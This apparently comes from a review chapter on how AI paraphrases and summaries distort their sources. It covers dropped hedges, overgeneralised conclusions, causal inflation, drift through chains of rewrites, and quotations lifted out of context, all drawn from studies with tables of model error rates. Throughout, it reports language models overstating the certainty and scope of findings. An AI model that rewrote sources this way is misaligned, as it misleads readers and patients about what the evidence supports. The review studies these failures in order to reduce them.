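In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts about climate change with an AI that quoted from a library of research documents. One version showed the quotations as plain text with numbered citations. In the other, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red, and clicking on it opened the document at the right place. With the colours, people hovered over citations and quotations six times as often, but almost all the extra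 hovering was over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Their trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. They opened sources only slightly more often, 2.58 times per person compared with 1.77, and that difference could be chance.

The colours did direct attention to the right places. People hovered more over quotations with a poor match, and the researchers found faults in 79 of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red. For a busy reader, a reliable warning may be more useful than another link. But one participant, a professional, repeated the earlier complaint about length, calling the quotations "a big wall of text".

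A real quotation can also make a reader less careful about the next one. One of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed looked up a quotation in the source because they had received inaccurate ones from AI tools before. The quotation's two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The participant noticed that something was slightly off, but decided the quotation was correct and didn't check the next two.

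## How paraphrase changes meaning

Worledge and colleagues define a paraphrase as a rewording that carries all the information in its source passage and nothing more. In practice, rewording often changes a passage's meaning without any new evidence, a fault known as paraphrase drift. The change may involve only a word or two, and the new sentence can still look like a fair version of the original.

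### Five kinds of drift

The invented hospital report contained this line:

> A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals.

The table shows how paraphrase can change its meaning. Two of the changes need a different source, so the table also includes an imaginary study that only compared nurses who chose to nap with nurses who didn't, and an imaginary report that makes a recommendation.

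| Change | Source | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | A nap may cut medication errors by 15%. | A nap cuts medication errors by 15%. |
| Widened population | Errors fell among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals. | Errors fell among nurses. |
| Association turned into cause | Nurses who napped made 15% fewer errors. | Napping prevented 15% of errors. |
| "Should" turned into "must" | Hospitals should offer night nurses a nap. | Hospitals must offer night nurses a nap. |
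| Lost attribution | According to one report, a nap may cut errors. | A nap may cut errors. |

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical report by dropping a hedge. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3, a small language model, presented the disease as the explanation. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat the wrong illness.

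When a writer cuts detail, the paraphrase tends to cover a wider population than the original, as happened to the 1980 letter on addiction. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, describe a trial in which a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the conclusion it was summarising.

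*Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) uses a seven-point scale for causal claims. Its upper five levels run from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". A single paraphrase can move a claim up this scale. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the original wording was that each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". That claim needs stronger evidence than the original, because women who make healthy choices may differ from other women in ways that also affect their risk.

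Some steps on the scale matter less than others. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which readers didn't consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might". For the nap sentence, this suggests that most of the distortion comes from changing "may cut" to "cuts".

A change from "should" to "must" turns advice into an obligation. Peters and Chin-Yee instead counted summaries that introduced a recommendation where the source had only described a result. When simply asked for a summary, four older models did this for 1.5% to 3% of 200 abstracts. They turned recommendations into descriptions slightly more often (2% to 5%), so there is little sign that these models generally tended to add advice.

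Attribution shows readers that a claim rests on one study and where to check it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people how best to report a statistically significant result. Given four wordings, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time. One of its explanations was that too much attribution to the study "can dilute the message". DeepSeek's model mostly chose the wording most people preferred.

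### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of the first kind of drift, which they call certainty distortion. Let *c*(*x*) be the degree of certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. If *s* is a source text and *r* is a rewrite of it, the change in certainty is

δ = *c*(*r*) − *c*(*s*)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source (inflation), and a negative δ means that it sounds less certain (deflation). Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero:

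CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of pairs)

The measure reflects how often certainty changes but not by how much. Turning "may" into "can" could count the same as turning it into "definitely does".

The researchers don't compute *c*. When they tried existing programs that score one text at a time, the programs detected falls in certainty but mostly missed rises, because sentences that were already fairly confident got nearly the top score. They therefore had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. They labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B" without identifying the original, and this LLM judge chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

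To test the judge, they recruited people online to compare 240 of the pairs, with each person comparing 20. They excluded nine people for inattention and similar problems, which left 129 annotators. These annotators had all matched the majority answer on at least four of five practice questions, but agreement among them was still low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.25. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator.

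The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one human reader, but readers often disagree about whether a particular pair differs at all, so the rates below are more trustworthy as comparisons than as exact counts. An earlier version of the judge, tested on 100 pairs written to express equal certainty, marked 13 as different and rated the rewrite as more certain in nine of those. False positives like these might account for most of a distortion rate of 12% or 13%, but not most of a rate of 75%.

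### Certainty usually goes up

The researchers took 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, which pairs findings from scientific papers with news reports about them, and 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a database of chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences because these contained a hedge or a similar expression. Five models paraphrased the sentences from both collections. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as if for the *New York Times* and the X-ray findings in simpler language for patients.

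| Certainty distortion | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

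Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 inflated claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated them on both kinds of text. The GPT model inflated X-ray findings three times as often as it deflated them but was roughly balanced on science. Llama was balanced on science and deflated X-ray findings more often than it inflated them.

The models inflated certainty most when the source was least certain, which is where inflation does the most harm. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

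In the news versions, Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which present a result as settled. The GPT model tended to keep "We find" and the source's verbs, and changed the level of certainty less. This is some evidence that staying close to the source's wording helps preserve its level of certainty, even when the writer isn't quoting.

Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray findings were distorted less because they concern individual patients, about whom a model has no stock phrases. The instructions may be a simpler explanation. The prompt for paraphrasing science included a rule against copying phrases from the source, which encourages models to change words like "may" and "suggests". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray findings had no such rule. The prompt for simplifying X-ray findings required the models to preserve all clinical information and add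 no interpretations, and it produced the lowest distortion of any task for four of the five models. An AI that avoids the source's words for the sake of originality may make its paraphrases less accurate.

The cause of the inflation is unknown. Belem and colleagues asked each model about the claims separately to test whether models strengthen claims they already "believe", and found no meaningful relationship. Models may learn to sound confident during training because the people who rate their answers prefer confident ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also raise this possibility, but neither study tested it.

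### Whether larger models do better

Most of the models in the table are small, cheap versions, so the researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger ones. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. Among OpenAI's models, the full-sized gpt-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than the nano version. Size made no consistent difference to X-ray paraphrases, where the largest model tested from each company still changed the certainty of 19% to 27% of sentences. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

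gpt-5.4-mini had the lowest rates in both tasks, 39.5% and 11.1%, but it was also the judge and may have been lenient towards its own phrasing. A separate program ranked the three OpenAI models in the same order, which makes such leniency less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Certainty changed less often in longer texts. When the five original models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched with the source. They inflated certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they deflated it. For whole X-ray reports, the rate of changed certainty was only 2% to 5%. The researchers haven't checked this version of the judge against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than the sentence-level ones.

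### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee studied how broadly a summary states its conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models and had experts code each conclusion as "restricted" or "generalized". A conclusion counted as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective"
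- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already had such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first with a plain request and then with a prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Summaries with generalized conclusions | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
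| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The abstract of their paper gives a range of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. These are the figures above minus the 20% of abstracts that were already general. Claude models did best, and overall their summaries weren't significantly broader than the original abstracts. But a later Claude model had one of the highest rates of certainty distortion in news rewriting, so it would be unwise to treat any company's models as safe for every kind of rewording.

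The definition of overgeneralisation is strict. One listed example is a summary stating that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not result in significantly more". Many readers would accept that change. The researchers also assess only whether the source made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

The 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, still gives some reason to care about tense. Its 432 human participants, along with ChatGPT-5 and a DeepSeek model, rated 18 real research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a bare present-tense claim, in the past tense or with a hedge. On average, respondents rated how widely a conclusion applied 0.36 points lower for the past-tense versions than for the bare ones, and 0.30 points lower for the hedged versions. They also found the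 past tense very slightly more credible, so keeping it needn't make a summary less convincing.

Reading the same sentences, laypeople rated the conclusions as applying more widely than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) or biomedical researchers did (by 0.48 points). Both AI models' ratings were higher still. A scientist may write "statins reduce the risk" with unstated limits in mind, which neither a model summarising the sentence nor a reader of the summary is likely to infer.

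### What instructions can fix

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, don't invent content, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards inflation. The other two reduced inflation and deflation by similar proportions.

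This is a useful improvement, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the source's level of certainty. Overstating and understating it had become about equally common, so the errors would roughly cancel out over many sentences, but a reader who relies on a single sentence could still be misled.

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for accuracy, the odds of a generalized conclusion roughly doubled, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it. Together, the two studies suggest naming the property to preserve, such as certainty, rather than asking for accuracy in general.

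The evidence is contradictory on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made all five models distort certainty more, mainly by overstating it. Comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty would be more reliable than adjusting the temperature. Belem and colleagues suggest this check but haven't tested it.

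### How often people do the same

Human writers also change meaning when they paraphrase, so AI should be judged by whether it does this more than they do. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), annotators with relevant degrees compared findings in papers with reports of the same findings in news articles and tweets. The causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, and the report was more general than the paper in 49%. In the news articles alone, certainty rose in 33% of cases and a causal claim became stronger in 14%.

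These figures probably overstate the problem. The annotators often disagreed with one another, and for causality and certainty they labelled each text separately. Two unreliable labels will often differ even when the texts don't. Belem and colleagues applied their judge, which compares texts side by side, to human-written news from the same collection and found certainty distortion in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the AI models' news versions. The human journalists had other aims and more context, so the comparison wasn't controlled.

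Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and expert summaries of 100 medical articles, using summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds that an AI summary had a generalised conclusion were almost five times those for an expert summary. However, university press offices may not meet the high standard set by experts writing for doctors.

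Sumner and colleagues checked 462 press releases from leading British universities, and the news stories based on them, against the original papers. Bratton and colleagues did the same with press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Went further than the paper | Press releases, 2011 | News, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 36% | 51% | 55% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 39% | 27% | 49% |
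| Claims about humans from animal or other non-human studies | 36% | 47% | 21% | 33% |

The figures for advice are the least reliable. Bratton and colleagues point out that their method would count it as exaggeration if a journalist reported a benefit of chocolate and sensibly added that readers shouldn't eat too much.

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. In the 2011 sample, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it hadn't. In the later sample, the figures were 82% and 16%. The studies can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but journalists commonly work from them, and someone who paraphrases a paraphrase can't tell what the first one lost.

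### Rewriting a rewrite

AI systems can form similar chains. One model summarises a retrieved passage, another answers from the summary, and a user pastes the answer into a document that someone else's AI will summarise. To test how repeated paraphrasing affects certainty, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared each result with the original. With X-ray findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Deflation hardly increased. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase and the rates then levelled off.

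A short calculation shows how errors would build up in the simplest case. Suppose that each paraphrase inflates a proportion *p* of the sentences that are still intact, and that an inflated sentence stays inflated. After *n* paraphrases, the inflated share is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each paraphrase inflated 20% of the remaining sentences (*p* = 20%), five in a row would inflate 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This formula assumes that the paraphrases are independent, so that a sentence left unchanged by the first four is as likely to change in the fifth as it was in the first. The actual figure is 40%, so that assumption is wrong. After the first paraphrase inflates 20%, each of the next four needs to inflate only about 7% of the remaining sentences to reach 40%. The sentences with the most fragile hedges probably change first, and a model may also find less to alter in its own wording. Compounding a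 one-step error rate can therefore greatly overstate the damage from a chain of paraphrases.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains, in which small models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each round, another model broke the text into individual facts and checked them against the original, giving a score between 0 and 1. The score fell by an average of between 0.004 per round, for news translated through French by a Llama model, and 0.040, for book summaries translated through Thai by a Mistral model.

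In one Thai chain, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the second round, the car was only damaged. By the tenth, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

Multiplying the average loss per round by the number of rounds doesn't give the total loss. At a loss of 0.04 a round, a perfect score would reach zero after 25 rounds, but the chains ran for 100. In the most complicated chains, which passed through four other languages, the score had fallen to 0.054 by the tenth round and barely changed after that.

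These experiments show that a chain can't recover a lost fact, because later steps never see the original. They can't show how quickly ordinary English paraphrase loses meaning, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results of a chain through Thai also depend on how well the models handle Thai. In a smaller test closer to paraphrase, Mohamed and colleagues had the models repeatedly rephrase 30 news texts, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts' overall similarity to the originals fell quickly, while their factual accuracy fell more steadily and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Few real texts are paraphrased anywhere near that many times, so the first few rounds matter most.

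Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, give another reason to doubt that the steps are independent. They ran chains of 50 rewrites and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, though not whether they stayed accurate. For each property they fitted a line,

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

where *I* and *s* are constants. If *s* is close to zero, texts end up at much the same value wherever they started. The pull towards a common end point was weaker when the models had to rephrase a text than when they had more freedom, such as taking inspiration from it. Drift of this kind has a direction, as certainty inflation does, so later rewrites can't be relied on to cancel out earlier ones. A system can avoid the build-up by going back to the source for each new version, which leaves it with the errors of a single paraphrase.

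## Copied summaries, rewritten summaries and quotations out of context

Copying more of a source's wording is an obvious way to avoid changing a claim's meaning. Researchers who build automatic summarisers have studied this approach for years, mostly on news articles. On average, summaries that copy more contain fewer unsupported statements, but even a summary made entirely of sentences copied exactly can misrepresent its source.

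### Measuring how much a summary copies

The usual measures of copying come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which describes 1.3 million news articles and the summaries that newsroom staff wrote for them. A program reads each summary from left to right. Starting at the first word, it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, marks that run as a copied fragment, and repeats the search from the word after it. It counts a word as new if the word occurs nowhere in the article.

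Let |*S*| be the number of words in the summary and |*f*| the number of words in a copied fragment *f*. Adding up over all the fragments,

coverage = Σ|*f*| ÷ |*S*|

density = Σ|*f*|² ÷ |*S*|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a copied fragment (this is unrelated to citation coverage). Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with words that weren't copied counting as zero. The formula squares each fragment's length because every word in a five-word fragment counts as five, so the fragment adds 25 to the total.

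The table shows both measures for two ten-word summaries of the invented line "A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals". Differences in capitalization don't count.

| Summary | Lengths of copied fragments | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping before the shift could cut medication errors by 15%. | 3, 5 | (3 + 5) ÷ 10 = 0.8 | (9 + 25) ÷ 10 = 3.4 |
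| Medication may cut errors by 15% among nurses in hospitals. | 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | (1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.0 | (1 + 4 + 16 + 4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 2.6 |

The second summary takes every word from the report but is false, because it credits medication with preventing errors. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Density is better at detecting this kind of scrambling, but it also depends on length. A copy of the whole line would have a density of 17 because the line has 17 words.

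Some professional writers copy much more than others. Grusky and colleagues found that BuzzFeed's summaries rarely contain long runs of copied text, while those in the CNN/Daily Mail collection, a standard test set for summarisation systems, rely heavily on copying.

### Faithfulness at the same level of copying

Early systems that wrote summaries in new words were unreliable. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) cites two studies of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The first, from 2018, found that about 30% of rewritten summaries contained something that didn't follow from the article. The second, from 2021, used a broader definition of error and found that about 42% were unfaithful. Researchers proposed various ways to reduce these rates, and several seemed to work.

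Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues suspected in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) that some of these methods worked by making the model copy more. They looked at models trained to write a headline from an article's first sentence, using Gigaword, a collection of about four million news items. The models with higher coverage also scored higher on three automatic measures of faithfulness. A model's score might therefore improve only because it copied more, not because it had become better at rewording.

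To separate the two, they built a control by sorting the training examples into four equal groups, based on how much the human-written headline copied from the article. They trained a separate model on each group, without adding any technique to improve faithfulness. Crowd workers then judged each model's output for 200 articles, with three workers per output. The faithfulness score is the share of "faithful" verdicts.

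Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four control models gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much faithfulness a model can gain from copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues argue that a method deserves credit only if it lies above this curve, meaning it is more faithful than a control that copies just as much. They call this improvement "effective faithfulness". The last column of the table gives estimates of it, with the curve approximated by straight lines between the four control points.

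| Model (Gigaword) | Coverage | Rated faithful | Points above or below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary model, trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 |
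| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well. DAE trains only on the words a checking program marks as supported. Both beat the ordinary model, but neither beats the control.

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying. Their Gigaword figures only partly support this. On their curve, raising coverage from the ordinary model's level to Loss Truncation's adds about 0.6 points of faithfulness, but Loss Truncation gained 3.8. It therefore did something besides copying, although the result was no better than training on a more uniform quarter of the data. Each score rests on only 600 verdicts, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

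Their own method takes the four control models' headlines for each article. A program trained on the crowd workers' verdicts then picks the least copied headline that it classifies as faithful. This method copied much less than the ordinary model and was about as faithful. When the researchers used the human verdicts to make the same choice, 98% of the ratings were "faithful", with a coverage of only 63.6%. So for nearly every article, at least one of the four headlines was faithful, and many of those were well reworded, but they were hard to recognise automatically.

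### Summaries by current models

Rewritten summaries have improved since then, so the gap has probably narrowed, but copied summaries still seem to be more faithful. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used an automatic checker to compare summaries with their source documents. Purely copied summaries were the most faithful, and freely rewritten ones were closest to the reference answers. Summaries made by extracting passages and then rewriting them were almost as faithful as the copied ones and closer to the reference answers.

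Nudging a model towards copying can also help. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that encourages a language model to reuse two-word sequences from the source. The resulting summaries contained fewer new phrases, but human raters found them more faithful and just as readable.

Public leaderboards measure how often rewritten summaries contain errors, but they don't include copied summaries for comparison. Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported statements, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Several models built for step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%, and the then-new Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. These rates are well below the 2018 figure of 30%, even though the articles are harder.

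They also depend on Vectara's own detector. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a leaderboard that uses a language model as the judge, with rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work on both leaderboards, acknowledges that both specialised detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify such errors.

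*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test. Models answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it, and a response fails if even one of its claims lacks support. A response also fails if it avoids errors by being vague. One disqualified response to a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy said only that wind energy was renewable and clean but had "some challenges too".

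| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Some newer models did worse than their predecessors, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 far below GPT-5. The absolute scores are rough, because the two LLM judges agreed with human raters on only 76% and 72% of 320 test responses. The humans accepted about 79% of those responses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often, but it would have caught no errors.

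*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five kinds of material, from Chinese novels to European Union law. Human raters preferred the human-written summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but lower than GPT and Claude for coherence. The lead in faithfulness and informativeness was larger for summaries that people wrote specially for the study, which no model could have seen in training.

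The human writers used a more varied vocabulary than the models and followed the source's order less closely, which suggests that they reworded more, so copying probably doesn't explain their lead. If so, rewording doesn't have to make a summary unfaithful, and models could improve without copying more. The one exception to the human lead was popular science, where the human summaries fell below the models' average when the checkers accepted only the source as evidence, because the writers had added background explanations. The human summaries recovered when the checkers could also consult outside sources.

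Faithful rewriting can also be wordy. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), human raters gave GPT-5 the highest score of five systems for faithfulness (4.42) and the lowest for conciseness (3.17). The most concise system left out important content. Length was the most common complaint about Worledge and colleagues' quoted answers, so cautious rewriting may lose some of its advantage over quotation.

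### Training a model to copy

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to question answering. It begins with RAGTruth, a dataset in which six models answer 839 questions from supplied passages and annotators have marked the unsupported words. The models that copied more, measured by both coverage and density, had a lower rate of unsupported words. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because there are only six models and they differ in much besides copying.

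They then tried three prompts that make a model copy. The first has it select relevant sentences and put them in order. The second also lets it add short transitions between them. In the third, one model drafts an answer and another criticises it, over and over, until the answer copies enough. With Llama 3.1, the ordered sentences scored an average of 91.4 out of 100 on automatic measures of faithfulness, the repeatedly revised answers 88.7, and ordinary answers with citations 77.4. The revised answers read more smoothly than the ordered sentences. Ladhak and colleagues found that automatic measures tend to favour copying, so the copied answers' lead over ordinary ones may be exaggerated.

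A language model also ranked the answers by how well they avoided distorted facts and false causal links. Surprisingly, with three of the four models tested, the answers from the prompt that allowed transitions came last or second to last. A likely reason is that a linking word such as "therefore" adds a claim that neither of the copied sentences it connects contains.

In the second stage, Long and colleagues used such responses to train small models. They started from 365 questions with passages, while competing methods that involved training used between 10,000 and 32,580 examples. For each question, they generated three ordinary responses and three with a lot of copying, filtered out the weak ones, and had a language model rank the rest. When they knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best high-copying response and added wrong answers to the other high-copying responses.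 They then trained the models to prefer the best response to the others.

The main test was the part of the FaithEval benchmark where the supplied passage contradicts what the model has learned. The benchmark's title gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows. A model passes if it gives the passage's answer instead of the true one.

| Accuracy on FaithEval | Best competing method | Copy-Paste | Gain in percentage points |
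|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 77.1% | 89.3% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.2% | 92.8% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.1% | 92.6% | 24.5 |

These are large gains from so little data, but the comparison favours Copy-Paste in two ways. The biggest gain is on Llama 3.1, where Copy-Paste was compared only with two methods that involve no training. Also, 241 training examples came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed them from the test, but the model was still trained on questions of the same kind. On another benchmark, ConFiQA, a competing method trained on ConFiQA did better than Copy-Paste with Llama 3.

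FaithEval also rewards a model for repeating false statements that appear in the passage. This is right for a system that has to report what a document contains, but dangerous if the document is wrong, and Long and colleagues warn that their method may reproduce biased or incorrect sources word for word. Their analysis suggests that the training mainly weakened the models' reliance on their own memory. Average accuracy on ordinary, truthful passages also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

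### Five ways for copied sentences to mislead

A copied sentence can't contain a wrong name or number unless the source does. Its meaning may still depend on the sentences around it, and a summary that leaves those out can change that meaning. Zhang and colleagues had 16 extractive systems summarise each of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, which gave 1,600 summaries. Four annotators, including two of the researchers, spent about three months looking for five types of problem. Coreference is the link between a word such as "that" or "he" and what it refers to, and discourse is the way words such as "but" connect sentences. The first four examples come from an article about an Indian army team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest.

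| Type | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | After a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top, the next begins "That's why" and describes the army's plan. In the article, "that" refers to the rubbish. | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | The summary opens with "That's why", so readers never learn the reason. | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash". In fact, they died trying to climb the mountain. | 1.1% |
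| Incomplete discourse | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", and readers can't tell what the "but" is contrasting. | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | A summary of a different article gives the impression that football players and wrestlers won a contest by eating 13 pounds of steak. | 4.9% |

At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the copied summaries. That is close to the 30% for rewritten summaries in the 2018 study, but the 2018 figure covers only summaries that didn't follow from the article. Only the two "incorrect" types of problem clearly fit that description, and they affected at most 5% of the copied summaries. Most of the other problems leave the reader confused rather than misinformed. Copying was therefore much safer than the rewriting of the time, though not completely safe.

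The rate for misleading information is the most subjective. Of the 149 summaries that received this label from at least one of their two annotators, Zhang and colleagues counted only the 79 that received it from both.

The safest system copied the article's first three sentences, which usually belong together. The two worst systems picked the text that best matched a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article, and one of them joined pieces smaller than a sentence. This is a reason for an AI to quote one continuous passage rather than several fragments. The systems predate current language models, which could presumably avoid opening a quotation with "That's why", so today's rates may be lower.

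Automatic measures of faithfulness mostly missed these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared five existing measures with the number of problem types that annotators found in each summary. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.37, and the other four ranged from −0.04 to 0.17. Several of these measures check each sentence against the source, and a copied sentence nearly always passes. This weakens comparisons such as the one in *GenerationPrograms*, where an automatic checker rated copied summaries as the most faithful.

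Zhang and colleagues' own measure, ExtEval, flags words such as "but" when the sentence they connect to is missing, and words such as "that" when their meaning has changed or disappeared. It had a correlation of 0.54. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it flagged an incorrect coreference, but it found fewer than half of those that the annotators had marked. A simple program repaired 16 of the 28 by replacing the unclear word with the name or phrase it stood for.

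### A quotation from an exam question

Worledge and colleagues' system answered a question about the right to property under the Indian constitution by quoting a multiple-choice option as fact: "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The sentence came from a website of exam questions, where it was one of two numbered statements and students had to decide which were correct. The statement happens to be true, but the page doesn't present it as fact, and the system could just as easily have quoted a false one.

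Only three of the 1,383 citations in the quoted answers failed to support their sentences, and in all three the system had taken the quotation out of context. In the entailed answers, 23 of 998 citations failed, mostly because the answer was more specific than its source or only shared keywords with it.

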